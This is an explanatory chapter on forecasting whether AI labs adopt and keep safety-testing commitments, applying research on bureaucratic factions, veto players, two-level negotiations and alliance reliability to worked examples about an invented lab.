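The quickest way to infer each group's position is to assume that officials want whatever suits their department, a rule Allison made famous as "where you stand depends on where you sit". Some cases seem to support it. In a 1986 study of the Iran rescue decision, quoted by Redd and Mintz, Hollis and Smith found departmental loyalties so striking that they wondered whether officials who swapped jobs would have swapped preferences too.

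Rhodes tested a version of this idea on the American navy, where it should have worked especially well. Naval officers belong to rival communities of aviators, submariners and surface sailors. The chief of naval operations, the navy's top officer, comes from one of the three and has much influence over what the navy buys. Rhodes compared procurement budgets from fiscal years 1956 to 1988, shipbuilding from 1953 to 1988 and changes in the fleet from 1950 to 1986, allowing for wars and, in the spending data, for long-term trends. Chiefs who were aviators did not get a detectably larger share of the money for aircraft. Chiefs who were submariners built, if anything, slightly fewer submarines.

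One navy chief, Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface officer, wrote in his memoirs that he had corrected an overemphasis on aviation under his three predecessors. Aircraft received an average of 35.5% of the procurement budget under those three and 34.5% under Zumwalt, a difference well within the ordinary variation from year to year. The share rose compared with his immediate predecessor, under whom it had been 31.6%.

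Thirty-three budgets under a handful of chiefs are too few to reveal a small effect, and the submarine results are hard to interpret because Rickover, who favoured submarines whoever was chief, served for so long. But the navy's rivalries were real in other matters, such as promotions. John Lehman, a former navy secretary, recalled that one submariner chief secured promotion to captain for 80% of the eligible submariners, while only about half of the aviators and surface sailors got it. A group can therefore be a faction on promotions without having much effect on the fleet. Rhodes found that shared ideas about what naval war would be like explained the composition of the fleet better than the unions did. The equivalent in a lab might be a belief, shared by the safety and product staff, that two weeks of testing is plenty, which a map of their disagreements would leave out.

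The rule is also a poor predictor of what people recommend. *Informing the Leader* (Schub 2022) and its supporting information cover 61 occasions from the Eisenhower to the Carter presidency when American leaders considered using force. The records contain 5,404 contributions by 176 speakers, in memos to the president and in meetings he attended. Schub coded by hand whether civilian officials from the State Department or the Defense Department took the more aggressive position. Defense did so in 30% of cases and State in 25%, and in the rest there was no real difference. So the two departments disagreed in more than half of the cases, but when they did, a prediction that Defense would be the more aggressive would have been right only about 55% of the time.

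Individual officials also changed sides. In 1969 the secretary of defence, Melvin Laird, approved of bombing Cambodia and the secretary of state, William Rogers, opposed it. Three years later Laird opposed using B-52 bombers against industrial sites in Hanoi and Haiphong, and Rogers went along with the bombing.

Officials' jobs predicted what they talked about. Schub used a program trained on 475 hand-sorted passages to classify advice as mainly about the adversary's military or mainly about its politics, such as how united it was and how much it would endure. Advice from the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs was mainly about politics in 21% of cases, and State Department advice in the same crisis was more than twice as likely to be. State officials also used slightly more words expressing uncertainty (5.6% of what they said, against 5.0% for other agencies), partly because an adversary's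 politics are harder to observe than its military.

People in a lab may disagree because they have different information, even if they share the same aims. For example, a safety lead may talk to the chief executive about failed tests while a product lead who hasn't seen the results talks about customers. Before recording a conflict of aims, a forecaster should find out whether each side knows what the other knows. If sharing the test results would end the disagreement, the two groups are not factions on this decision.

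When an official's office is a poor guide to what they will recommend, their past may be a better one. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, collected records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They estimated how hawkish each of 1,134 participants was by comparing their biographies with those of foreign-policy professionals who had answered surveys about the use of force. Someone at the 80th percentile of hawkishness was 72% more likely to recommend a conflictual policy than someone at the 20th. The hawkishness estimates are based on facts such as party, education and military service, so they may be quite wrong about any one person. Office matters somewhat too, since chairmen of the Joint Chiefs were generally more hawkish than secretaries of state, but secretaries of state also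 differed considerably from one another.

Most of this evidence comes from crises and other matters in which the president took part. Schub acknowledges that departmental interests may matter more in routine decisions or among officials who never meet the leader, and left uniformed officers out of the comparison of policy positions. Malis and Thrall (2025), in *Diplomatic Capacity and International Cooperation*, likewise argue that officials' own preferences shape foreign policy more when their superiors find it hard to supervise them. It therefore makes sense to start with each person's record on similar decisions when assessing a lab's department heads, and to rely more on job titles for middle managers with no public statements.

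### What reaches the leader

A leader's position depends partly on what other people tell her, so the map should include how information reaches her. *Bureaucrats Versus the Ballot Box in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Christensen and Redd, 2004) reports an experiment in which some decision-makers heard about the political consequences of their options from a separate political adviser, while others heard about them from the same organisational advisers who gave the rest of the advice. In both arrangements, decision-makers rejected options that looked bad politically, whatever their other merits. Having several organisational advisers could also change both the political evaluations and the final choice.

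An experiment leaves out the years of trust or irritation between a real leader and her advisers, but it still suggests looking for whoever can declare an option politically impossible. If a lab's communications director persuades the chief executive that strict testing would look like an admission of danger, the safety team may never get to argue for it. The director would then have much more influence on this decision than the size of the communications department suggests.

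How departments are connected to the leader and to each other also matters. Jost (2024), in *Bureaucracies at War*, asks why leaders start conflicts they go on to lose, and traces many of their mistakes to the institutions that inform them. Jost (2023), in *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises*, distinguishes three kinds of institution. Integrated institutions bring departments into the leader's discussions and let them challenge one another. Fragmented institutions keep departments away from the leader. Siloed institutions give departments access to the leader but discourage them from sharing information with each other. *Leaders, Bureaucracy, and Miscalculation in International Crisis* uses global data from 1946 to 2015 and finds that states with integrated institutions tend to do better in crises.

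Leaders do not always want such a system, because the institutions that inform them best also give the bureaucracy more power to punish them. A chief executive might have the same worry about a safety committee that sees everything and can go to the board. In a siloed lab, the chief executive's stated position on testing may be sincere but based on one department's account, and it could change a lot when she hears the other's. A forecaster therefore needs to give her position a wide range of possible values.

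### From the map to a forecast

The map becomes a forecast once each faction has three numbers. Its position is where it wants the outcome to be on the strictness scale. Its capability, from 0 to 1, is how much it could affect this decision if it used everything it had. Its salience, also from 0 to 1, is how much of that effort it will actually make, given everything else it has to do. The forecast is the average position, with each faction weighted by capability times salience:

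forecast = sum of (capability × salience × position) / sum of (capability × salience)

For the invented lab, the numbers might be these:

| Faction | Position | Capability | Salience | Weight | Weight × position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.44 |
| Product | 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Chief executive | 6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 2.40 |
| Total | | | | 0.88 | 4.74 |

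Dividing 4.74 by 0.88 gives 5.4. A forecaster who took the chief executive's position as the lab's would have predicted 6. She is the most powerful of the three, but testing is one of her many concerns, and the product staff lower the result more than the safety researchers raise it.

If revenue falls badly and the launch becomes the product team's only concern, the team's salience rises from 0.6 to 1.0 and its weight rises to 0.50. The forecast becomes 5.34 / 1.08, or 4.9. A forecaster who looked only at the chief executive's opinion would still predict 6. By estimating how events change salience, a forecaster can work out shifts in weights like the one the accident caused in the earlier three-department example.

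Capability is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate from outside. The best guide is usually who got their way in earlier disputes of the same kind. Only the ratios between factions' capabilities matter, since doubling them all leaves the forecast unchanged. For position, the forecaster should use the outcome a faction is working towards, because a team that wants 8 may open by asking for 10.

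The inputs are too uncertain to support a single forecast such as 5.4. Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that the pledge will be at 5 or stricter. The forecaster thinks the chief executive's position is 6 with a probability of 50%, and 5 or 7 with a probability of 25% each, and gives the revenue shock a 30% chance. Without the shock, the three positions give forecasts of 4.9, 5.4 and 5.8, so the pledge reaches 5 with a probability of 75%. With the shock, the forecasts are 4.6, 4.9 and 5.3, and the probability is 25%. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 60%. If the forecaster treated the chief executive as the whole lab, the probability would be 100%, because all three positions are at least 5.

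Even the 60% treats the formula as exact, which it isn't, and how well models built on such inputs have performed is a separate question. Work by Jost and colleagues gives modest support for averaging. They weighted each participant's hawkishness by how often that person spoke. The more hawks dominated a discussion, the more conflictual the president's decisions tended to be, even within the same administration. Averaging suits questions of degree better than choices between two options, since the average of releasing a model now and cancelling it may be something nobody wants. It also assumes that enough support can outweigh an objection, which is false when the objector has a veto.

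### Mistakes in the map

The most common mistake is probably to create a separate faction for every job title. If the forecaster lists product, sales and marketing separately, each at position 3 with capability 0.5 and salience 0.6, the forecast drops from 5.4 to 4.4 although the lab has not changed. This happens because the forecaster has counted the same influence three times. If merging groups with the same position changes the forecast, the forecaster has made this mistake. Three departments that share one source of power should split its capability between them, which keeps the forecast at 5.4 however many departments the forecaster lists. A department that has never taken a different side from another on this kind of decision probably does not need its own row.

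Forecasters can also easily mistake public dissent for power. Suppose 100 researchers at the lab sign an open letter demanding stricter tests. The letter is mainly evidence that they care, which the forecaster already knew. Raising the safety team's salience from 0.9 to 1.0 to reflect this changes the forecast only from 5.39 to 5.44, whereas raising its capability from 0.2 to 0.6 would change it to 6.1. Capability should go up if the signatories can harm the lab, for example by resigning together, and the lab cannot easily replace them.

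Dissent can also reduce people's influence. After Vice President Hubert Humphrey opposed escalation in Vietnam in 1965, President Johnson excluded him from discussions of the war. How much criticism outsiders hear also depends on whom a leader appointed. *Foreign Policy Appointments* models leaders who choose officials partly for their willingness to criticise a decision in public, so how much a department protests may reflect its head's independence or loyalty rather than its power. Forecasters can check whether earlier protests led to a change in a date, a budget or the wording of a policy. If nothing changed, the protest belongs under salience.

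Finally, a leader can stage a split. Jost and colleagues use the term "domesticated dissenter" for someone a leader includes in a meeting to give the appearance of debate about a decision already made. A chief executive who has settled on 6 might let her heads of safety and product argue in front of the staff for a month, then present 6 as a compromise between them. The right forecast is 6. A map that counts all three factions gives 5.4, which is wrong because the other two never had any say.

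Some debates in front of a leader are real. In a sample of 258 presidential meetings, Jost and colleagues found some disagreement in 64%. In about a third of their contributions, the presidents asked others for information or advice, though some of those questions may also have been for show. When a split is staged, the order of events tends to show it. For example, the lab may have signed a contract with outside testers before the argument began. People who have really lost an argument also usually try something else, such as appealing to the board or asking for a slower schedule. If both sides go straight back to work and the same dissenter loses the next argument, the leader probably decided both arguments in advance.

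## Will an agreement be reached?

A lab's promise to test its models often results from negotiations with a government or rival labs. Averaging the factions' positions works less well here, because anyone with a veto can stop an agreement however many others want it. The forecaster has to work out each side's win-set, the agreements that everyone on that side with a veto would accept.

### The Bonn summit

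*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) develops a theory of such negotiations from the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. Western economies were still weak after the first oil shock, and the United States wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies to help the others recover. The Germans and Japanese replied that careful managers should not have to bail out spendthrifts, and the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, complained about how much oil America imported. At the summit, Schmidt agreed to extra stimulus worth 1% of national output. The Japanese prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and President Carter promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments carried out almost all of these commitments.

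According to Putnam, a powerful minority inside each government already wanted what the other governments were demanding. An observer who treated each country as one actor would miss this and see only a trade of unwelcome concessions. Officials in Schmidt's office and economics ministry favoured more stimulus but had little hope of overcoming the finance ministry, the junior coalition party and the central bank. Schmidt privately agreed with them and let himself appear to be pushed. In Tokyo, the trade ministry and its allies used American pressure against a stubborn finance ministry. American negotiators occasionally invited other governments to press them harder on oil imports.

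Putnam calls this a two-level game. Each leader bargains with both foreign governments and domestic groups, and needs an agreement that both will accept. A foreign deal can also provide something that no domestic group could. For example, some American opponents of higher oil prices might accept them in return for export jobs, which depended on faster growth abroad. The losing side usually gets something too. Carter's political aides won a gradual schedule under which oil prices would reach world levels only in October 1981, well after the next presidential election.

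Putnam chose a summit that succeeded, and he concedes that it is hard to know what the governments would have done without it. Japanese insiders disagreed about this: a finance ministry official attributed the result 70% to foreign pressure and 30% to internal politics, while a trade ministry official guessed fifty-fifty. The case is good evidence that a minority can use an outside deal to win at home, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Forecasters can still look for similar divisions inside labs. If a government demands stricter testing from a lab whose safety researchers have spent a year arguing for it without success, agreement is probably more likely than the lab's public reluctance suggests.

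Division can also make a body willing to accept more than one deal. To adapt an example of Putnam's, suppose a majority of 100 legislators must approve an agreement on AI testing, which could use either government testers or private auditors. If 45 would accept only government testers, 45 would accept only private auditors, and 10 would accept either, both versions would pass by 55 votes to 45. If 90 would accept only government testers, the version with private auditors would fail by 90 votes to 10, and a foreign negotiator who could offer only that version would get no agreement.

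Division within one side doesn't help produce an agreement when its members want the same thing and differ only in how much they would risk to get it. In arms talks, for example, hardly anyone objects that a treaty disarms the enemy too much, so hardliners only make their own side more likely to reject the deal.

### What a veto does to a deal

Tsebelis, in *Veto Players* (2002), built a general theory of political systems around veto players. One of his results is that adding a veto player can shrink the win-set or leave it as it was, but can never enlarge it. The reason is simple. An agreement has to be acceptable to everyone at once, so

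new win-set = old win-set ∩ deals the new player accepts

where ∩ means the overlap between the two sets, and an overlap cannot be larger than either set.

Suppose a lab and a government are negotiating over outside testing, on the strictness scale from 0 to 10. The status quo is 2, the lab's chief executive wants 6 and the government wants 8. Each cares only about how far the outcome is from what it wants. Someone who wants v, when the status quo q is lower, will then accept anything from q up to

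2v − q

which is as far above v as the status quo is below it. The chief executive accepts anything from 2 to 10, and the government accepts anything above 2. Both would rather have 6 than anything looser and 8 than anything stricter, so a model with one actor per side predicts a deal between 6 and 8, or 7 if they split the difference. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula that picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains, gives 6. At 6 each side gains 4 over the status quo, and 4 × 4 = 16. At 7 the chief executive gains 3 and the government 5, which gives 15. The chief executive does slightly better under this formula because she is closer to the status quo and has less to lose if the talks fail.

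If the lab's product division wants 3 and has a veto, it accepts only deals from 2 to 4, because 4 is as far from 3 as the status quo of 2 is. The chief executive and the government both want the strictest deal they can get within that range, so the forecast falls from 7 to 4. If the division instead wants 1.5, it accepts only deals from 1 to 2. It therefore rejects everything stricter than the status quo, and there is no deal.

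Giving the lab's lawyers a veto too might make no difference. If they want 5, they accept anything from 2 to 8, which includes every deal the product division would accept. The number of vetoes is a poor guide to the outcome. Ganghof (2003) stresses that veto-player arguments explain how institutions affect policy given what the actors want, so the forecaster still has to find out what they want. The most useful step is usually to find the person most opposed to the change among those who can block it. In some negotiations that person is the leader. By Putnam's account, perhaps 80% of the American public and the Senate would have accepted the Versailles Treaty in 1919 with certain reservations, as would Britain and France, but the treaty failed because President Wilson refused the reservations.

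The forecast also depends heavily on what happens without a deal. Suppose the government has a law ready that will impose testing at 9 if the talks fail. The product division still wants 3, but it will now accept anything looser than 9. The chief executive accepts anything from 3 to 9. The government wants 8 and accepts 7 to 9. A deal between 7 and 8 is then possible, even though nobody has changed their mind about testing. If the law is a bluff and the division knows it, the limit is still 4.

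### Veto players and trade agreements

Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse (2007), in *Vetoing Co-operation*, tested whether veto players make agreements rarer. They studied preferential trade agreements, in which countries lower trade barriers for one another. Their data contain 339,910 yearly observations of pairs drawn from 194 countries between 1950 and 1999, and record whether each pair joined a new agreement the following year. They measured veto players with an index that starts at 0 and rises when other branches of government can block the leader, especially if other parties control those branches. The United States, for example, scores higher when the president's party does not control Congress.

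Raising one country's score from the average of about 0.18 to the highest in the data, about 0.67, cut the predicted chance of an agreement by more than half. Raising both countries' scores this way cut it by more than three-quarters. Most countries' scores differ by much less. By the same estimate, an increase of one standard deviation (0.21) in one country's score lowers the odds of an agreement by about 29%, which would reduce a pair's chance from the average of about 0.7% a year to 0.5%.

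These estimates control for the countries' trade, size, alliances, distance apart and other factors, but they are still correlations. They also depend on what counts as an agreement. When Mansfield and colleagues included hub-and-spoke arrangements, in which a bloc such as the European Union signs with an outside country, the estimated effect was less than half as large. The data also cover only which pairs joined agreements, not which pairs tried. Vetoes may have ended negotiations, or leaders who expected a veto may never have started any. This matters when forecasting talks already under way, because a leader who has started negotiating probably thinks she can get the result approved.

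Democracies usually have more veto players than dictatorships, but in the same estimates, moving from the most autocratic to the most democratic score is associated with more than double the odds of an agreement. A forecaster who counted only veto players would therefore underestimate how likely democracies are to reach one.

Veto players can also change what an agreement contains without stopping it. Elsig and Allee (2017), in *Veto Players and the Contents of Preferential Trade Agreements*, compared more than a dozen design features of postwar agreements and found that veto players systematically affected what the agreements included. Similarly, in the lab example, a division that wants 3 moves the agreement from 7 to 4 but doesn't prevent it. Vetoes can also delay agreement. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Veto power in committees* (2010), groups with a veto-holding member took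 longer to decide. A forecast that the parties will sign by a given date should therefore probably be lower than the forecast that they will sign at all.

### Paying for consent

A side payment can restore a deal that a veto has ruled out. The product division loses 3 from a deal at 7, because that is 4 away from the level it wants and the status quo is only 1 away. The chief executive gains 3 and the government gains 5, so their combined gain of 8 is more than enough to compensate the division. This makes the one-actor forecast of 7 possible again.

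The chief executive and the government still have to agree on who compensates the division. A deal at 4 requires no compensation and gives each of them 2. If the chief executive alone paid the division 3 to accept 7, she would have nothing left. If the government alone paid, it would keep 2, the same as at 4. Neither has a reason to pay alone, but both can do better than at 4 by sharing the payment. Together they do best at 6, where each gains 4 and the division loses only 2. If they split the payment equally, each keeps 3. With compensation, the most likely deal is therefore probably at the looser end of the one-actor range, but this depends on whether the government has anything that a product division wants, such as a large contract.

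Putnam adds that a side payment should go to the people whose consent is in doubt, regardless of its value to their side as a whole. To get the Panama Canal Treaty through the Senate, the Carter White House offered wavering senators inducements such as public works projects. Offering the same projects to firm supporters would have wasted money. Similarly, a general tax break for AI companies might be worth far more to a lab than a single contract, but do much less to win over the one division blocking a deal.

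Suppose the forecaster gives a 60% chance that the product division really has a veto. If it has one, there is a 70% chance that it wants 3 and a 30% chance that it wants 1.5. There is also a 25% chance that somebody arranges compensation when it is needed. The possible results are then:

- A deal at 6 or stricter, because there is no veto or because compensation removes it: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55%
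- A deal at 4: 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.7 = 31.5%
- No deal: 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.3 = 13.5%

A one-actor model with the same assumptions would give a 100% chance of a deal at 6 or stricter. Modelling the two sides as divided lowers the chance of any deal from 100% to 86.5%, a difference that may not justify the extra work. But it lowers the chance of a strict deal to 55%.

### Why doves pay more

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue in *The Ratification Premium* (2018) that a dovish president could have gone to China, as the hawkish Richard Nixon did, but would have had to make more concessions at home. A hawk would sign only an arms treaty he believed in. A dove may want to cut weapons even if the other side can't be trusted, so senators learn little from a dove's signature about whether the treaty is safe. The dove therefore needs an endorsement from a knowledgeable senator who is more hawkish than most,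 and that senator can ask for something in return.

In the model by Kreps and colleagues, the expert's endorsement persuades other senators even though the president gave him something in return, because they can see what he received and he would have demanded more to endorse a dangerous treaty. The concession is normally support for defence programmes that the treaty does not restrict, since a senator who called a treaty safe after receiving an unrelated benefit, such as a new motorway, would not be very convincing. As a result, the treaty reduces the country's total military effort by less than its text suggests.

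Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms control agreements with Moscow since 1945. Republican presidents signed nine, and Congress eventually approved them all. Democratic presidents signed six, and Congress approved four. These totals are weak evidence that Republicans win approval more easily, because if the two failures had fallen at random among the 15 agreements, both would have landed on Democrats one time in seven. Kreps and colleagues rely more on a comparison of two pairs of treaties. Nixon and George W. Bush had no trouble with ratification, while Carter and Barack Obama had to offer substantial side payments. Carter came close to trading higher defence spending for approval of the SALT II treaty before a series of crises changed American views of the Soviet Union. Those crises make it hard to tell how much of his difficulty came from being a dove. Partisanship is also hard to separate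 from hawkishness, because a senator who wants to deny the president a victory behaves much like one who distrusts the treaty.

The side payments for the 1963 test ban are especially clear. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. President Kennedy needed the Joint Chiefs of Staff to support it, because their opposition might have given doubtful senators a reason to vote against it. The chiefs agreed in return for four safeguards, which were a vigorous programme of underground tests, well-maintained weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing and better monitoring of other countries. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The United States then carried out more tests underground than it had in total before the treaty. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the signature could still have been badly wrong about the amount of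 testing.

In 2010 the New START treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, came with a plan to spend about $85 billion over ten years on the American nuclear weapons complex. Senator Jon Kyl led the Republican bargaining for this money and then voted against the treaty. Thirteen other Republicans voted for it, and it passed 71 to 26. Some of the money would probably have been spent anyway, so ratification probably cost less than $85 billion. Kyl's vote shows that a faction can accept a concession and still oppose the agreement.

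A similar problem could arise inside an AI lab. If a chief executive known for her caution proposes that her lab and a rival both delay their next models, her board may wonder whether she trusts the rival or simply wants a delay. The head of product could reassure the board, and might ask for more computing power for the following model in return. The delay would still happen, but it would slow the lab less than it appeared to. Nobody has tested the ratification premium on AI labs, so this is only an analogy.

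### Do tied hands get better terms?

Negotiators can benefit from having people on their own side who resist concessions. Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator who visibly cannot make concessions is in a strong position, because the other side must offer something she can accept or go without a deal. Political scientists call this the Schelling conjecture. The lab example shows when it works. In this table, the government and the chief executive agree on 7 unless the product division has a veto and won't accept 7, in which case they take the strictest deal it will accept.

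| What the division wants | Strictest deal it accepts | Likely deal | Chief executive's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | – | 7 | 3 |
| 4.5 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.5 | Nothing above 2 | None | 0 |

The chief executive gains from the veto only if the division wants something between 3.5 and 4.5. She does best when it wants 4, because she can then truthfully tell the government that 6, her own preference, is as far as the lab will go. A more extreme division pulls the deal below what she wants or prevents it. Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff reached a similar conclusion in their formal work on trade talks, where only a legislature that is not too extreme strengthens the executive's bargaining position.

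Both sides may have such constraints. In *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, Tarar (2001) found that a tightly constrained negotiator gets better terms if the other side's constraints are loose or moderate. When the two sides are unsure of each other's limits, the opposite can happen, and delay can leave both worse off than if neither had been constrained.

Many of these models treat approval as a single vote on a final offer. Humphreys's *Strategic Ratification* lets the people who must approve a deal reject an acceptable one in the hope of a better offer later. The need for their approval can then help the negotiator even when those people would prefer every possible deal to the status quo. So a forecaster should ask whether rejection would end the talks or start another round.

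Evidence from real negotiations is mixed. *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), case studies that Putnam edited with Peter Evans and Harold Jacobson, gave the conjecture little support. Evans concluded that leaders seldom tied their own hands on purpose and that it seldom worked when they did. But Meunier and her co-authors attribute the European Union's frequent successes in trade talks with the United States to the constraints its institutions place on its negotiators. These findings are compatible, because the Union's rules existed before any particular negotiation and the Americans therefore had less reason to suspect a trick. If a leader ties her hands during the talks, the other side has more reason to ask her to untie them.

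Strong leverage can also cause a leader to miss a good deal. In the model of *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023), hawks can renegotiate more effectively after an election because they can credibly threaten to walk away. If voters think about the future, this advantage can lead hawks to reject mutually beneficial deals before the election.

### Telling a real constraint from a bargaining claim

Nearly every negotiator has an incentive to say that her colleagues would never accept more. A British diplomat whom Putnam quotes called this "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation". Each side knows its own politics better than the other does, which makes the claim plausible but also makes it weak evidence.

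Suppose a forecaster starts with a 40% chance that the product division can block a deal. The chief executive then says that it can. If it is true, there is a 90% chance that she would say so, and if it is false, she might still say so 60% of the time. The probability rises to

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 50%

Suppose the forecaster instead learns that the division stopped a similar agreement last year against the chief executive's wishes. If a division with a real veto has a 50% chance of having such a record and one without has a 5% chance, the probability that this division has a real veto rises to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.03), or 87%, so one past refusal is much stronger evidence than a complaint made during the talks.

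Negotiators with real constraints often try to prove them. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to see Schmidt, and then explained his problems in Congress to the chancellor himself. Schmidt became convinced that freeing oil prices immediately was politically impossible but that freeing them by 1981 was feasible. Both beliefs helped Carter, because a negotiator wants the other side to think that the present offer will pass and that a slightly harsher one will not. A suspiciously precise limit may therefore be a bargaining tactic. The limit is more believable if the person said to be blocking the deal confirms it without the negotiator present, or if the negotiator puts a draft to a vote and loses.

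Leaders may also pretend to resist a deal they privately want, which is easier to miss. Schmidt acted as if others were forcing him to do what he privately wanted, and most American officials did not realise this. If a chief executive complains loudly about a government's demands but makes no effort to rally her board, customers or allies in the legislature against them, she may privately want to accept them.

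Forecasters shouldn't expect to be very good at judging the internal politics of labs and governments. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, whose study of international crises Putnam cites, found that top decision-makers were divided in half of their cases and that understanding the internal bargaining significantly improved predictions of the outcome. They also found that governments seldom tried to assess each other's internal politics, and did "pretty miserably" when they tried. The scholars who made the improved predictions knew far more about the disputes than the governments had.

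### From treaties to AI labs

Unlike most treaties, AI agreements often don't need a formal vote. A lab can sign a voluntary pledge without asking anyone outside the company, and the US-China talks on AI between 2024 and 2026 produced no treaty for the Senate to vote on. But Putnam's definition of ratification includes any process needed to endorse or implement an agreement. If a government accepts austerity in return for a loan and the unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed even though nobody has voted. Mansfield and colleagues likewise count a dictatorship's army as a veto player if the dictator needs its support.

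In a lab, this kind of veto could belong to the engineers who would have to prepare a model for outside testers, or to an investor whose money the lab needs next month. It differs from a senator's veto because the chief executive can often override it if she accepts some loss. In the example, the chief executive gains 2 from a deal at 4 and 3 from a deal at 7. If imposing 7 on the product division would lose her less than 1, say through delays and resignations, she would impose it, and the one-actor forecast would be right. If it would lose her more than 1, she would settle for 4. The forecaster needs to estimate that loss, which a yes-or-no list of who has a veto leaves out.

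Labs also lack the rule that makes treaty votes fairly easy to analyse. A legislature normally has to accept or reject the text its negotiators bring home, and any change has to be renegotiated with the other side. A lab's product division can accept a testing agreement and then ask for a narrower definition of "new model", and outsiders may never hear about the request. The trade and treaty studies are therefore a better guide to an agreement between a lab and a government with fixed wording than to a pledge that a lab writes and can revise by itself.

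The mechanism in those studies transfers to AI labs better than the numbers do. The estimate of a 29% reduction in the odds of a trade agreement came from comparing countries over half a century. Nobody has a comparable set of lab negotiations that includes the failed ones, so it would be a mistake to subtract 29% because a lab has a strong board. A forecaster can still use the studies to choose between explanations. If talks between a lab and a government have stalled, and the person blocking them has refused similar deals before, changing the offer to that person will probably do more than another meeting between the leaders.

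## Will the commitment be carried out and kept?

Suppose the invented lab signed its testing agreement with the government at 4 on the strictness scale. A year later, it releases a new model that the outside testers never saw. The chief executive intended to keep the agreement when she signed it, but the engineers who had to prepare a copy for the testers may have been busy with other work and never done it. Or they may have prepared the copy, but the launch team moved the release to an earlier date and left no time for the tests. Or the chief executive may have lost her job in the spring and been replaced by someone who had never liked the agreement.

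A one-actor model shows only that the lab broke its promise, whereas a forecaster who looked inside the lab could have checked beforehand whether the engineers had time for the work, whether the launch team's bonuses depended on the launch date, and how secure the chief executive's job was.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the lab's leadership keeps backing the agreement for the year. If it does, there is an 80% chance that the engineers do their part, and if they do, a 95% chance that nobody else stops the tests. The chance that the lab keeps the agreement is then 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or 68%. Guaranteeing the chief executive's job would raise this to 76%. Hiring enough engineers to make their part certain would attract much less attention, but would raise it from 68% to 86%.

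### When the people behind a pledge lose power

The repeated race between two labs can include a change of leadership. As before, each lab earns 10 while both hold back and 4 while both race, and a lab that breaks the promise alone earns 14 in that round. Suppose each round lasts a year, and every year there is a chance q that the governing coalition behind the pledge loses power in one of the labs, after which both race for good. Both labs see the change at once, so neither spends a year holding back alone.

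It is easiest to count what each choice is worth over and above racing for ever. Breaking the promise brings 14 this year instead of 4 and nothing extra later, so it is worth 10. Keeping it brings an extra 6 this year and in every later year that the pact survives, which is worth

6 + 6δ(1 − q) + 6δ²(1 − q)² + ... = 6 / [1 − δ(1 − q)]

This is at least 10 when

δ(1 − q) ≥ 0.4

A company that discounts the future at 10% a year, and sees an even chance that the race will still be open next year, has a δ of about 0.45. In the one-actor model, the pact is stable because 0.45 is above the threshold of 0.4. But if each lab's coalition has an 8% chance of falling in a year, q is about 0.15 and δ(1 − q) is about 0.38. Keeping the promise is then worth 9.7 and breaking it is worth 10. The pact fails immediately, while the leaders who favour it are still in charge, because neither lab expects it to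 last long enough.

This result depends on δ being close to the threshold. At δ = 0.9, the pact is stable for any q up to 0.56. But at q = 0.15, the chance that both coalitions last three years is 0.85³, or 61%. A forecaster who gave a three-year pledge a 95% chance because the pact is stable would be far too confident.

A new coalition may keep the pledge, so q should be the chance that the old coalition falls and its successor abandons the pledge. If half of all successors would keep it, q drops from 0.15 to 0.075, the product rises to 0.42 and the pact holds. Terms that bind a successor can therefore make today's leaders more willing to keep a pledge.

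The assumption that both labs see the change at once also matters. Suppose that only the rival's coalition might fall, and that its new leaders could race for a year before anyone noticed, leaving the other lab with a payoff of 2 that year. For the lab that could be deceived, the condition becomes δ(1 − 1.2q) ≥ 0.4. With δ at 0.45 and q at 0.10, the left side is 0.396, so the condition narrowly fails. If the change were visible, the left side would be 0.405 and the condition would hold.

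Military alliances are promises that often outlive the governments that made them. Brett Ashley Leeds found in 2003 that allies broke their commitments about 25% of the time in war. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) examined whether states maintained their alliances after power passed to a leader whose support came from different domestic groups. Democracies replace their leaders often, but a change of supporting coalition made a broken alliance more likely only in non-democracies.

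A one-actor account could explain part of this. A lost war or a new enemy may bring down a government and also make its alliance useless, in which case the old leader would have left it too. The difference between democracies and other states is harder to explain that way, and is also a problem for a simple faction model in which new leaders drop old promises. The legislatures, parties and officials that supported an alliance probably keep some power after an election. A commitment has less of this protection at a lab whose chief executive controls the board. But if she leaves and the same investors and senior staff choose her replacement, a forecaster shouldn't raise q much.

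### When nobody does the work

John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic account of decoupling in a 1977 article, "Institutionalized Organizations". They argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders expect them. The rules that please outsiders often get in the way of the work, so an organisation keeps those rules separate from what it does day to day. It leaves its goals vague, avoids close inspection and relies on everyone's good faith. A hospital can count the patients it treats and say less about how many it cures. Meyer and Rowan illustrated their theory but did not measure how common such gaps are.

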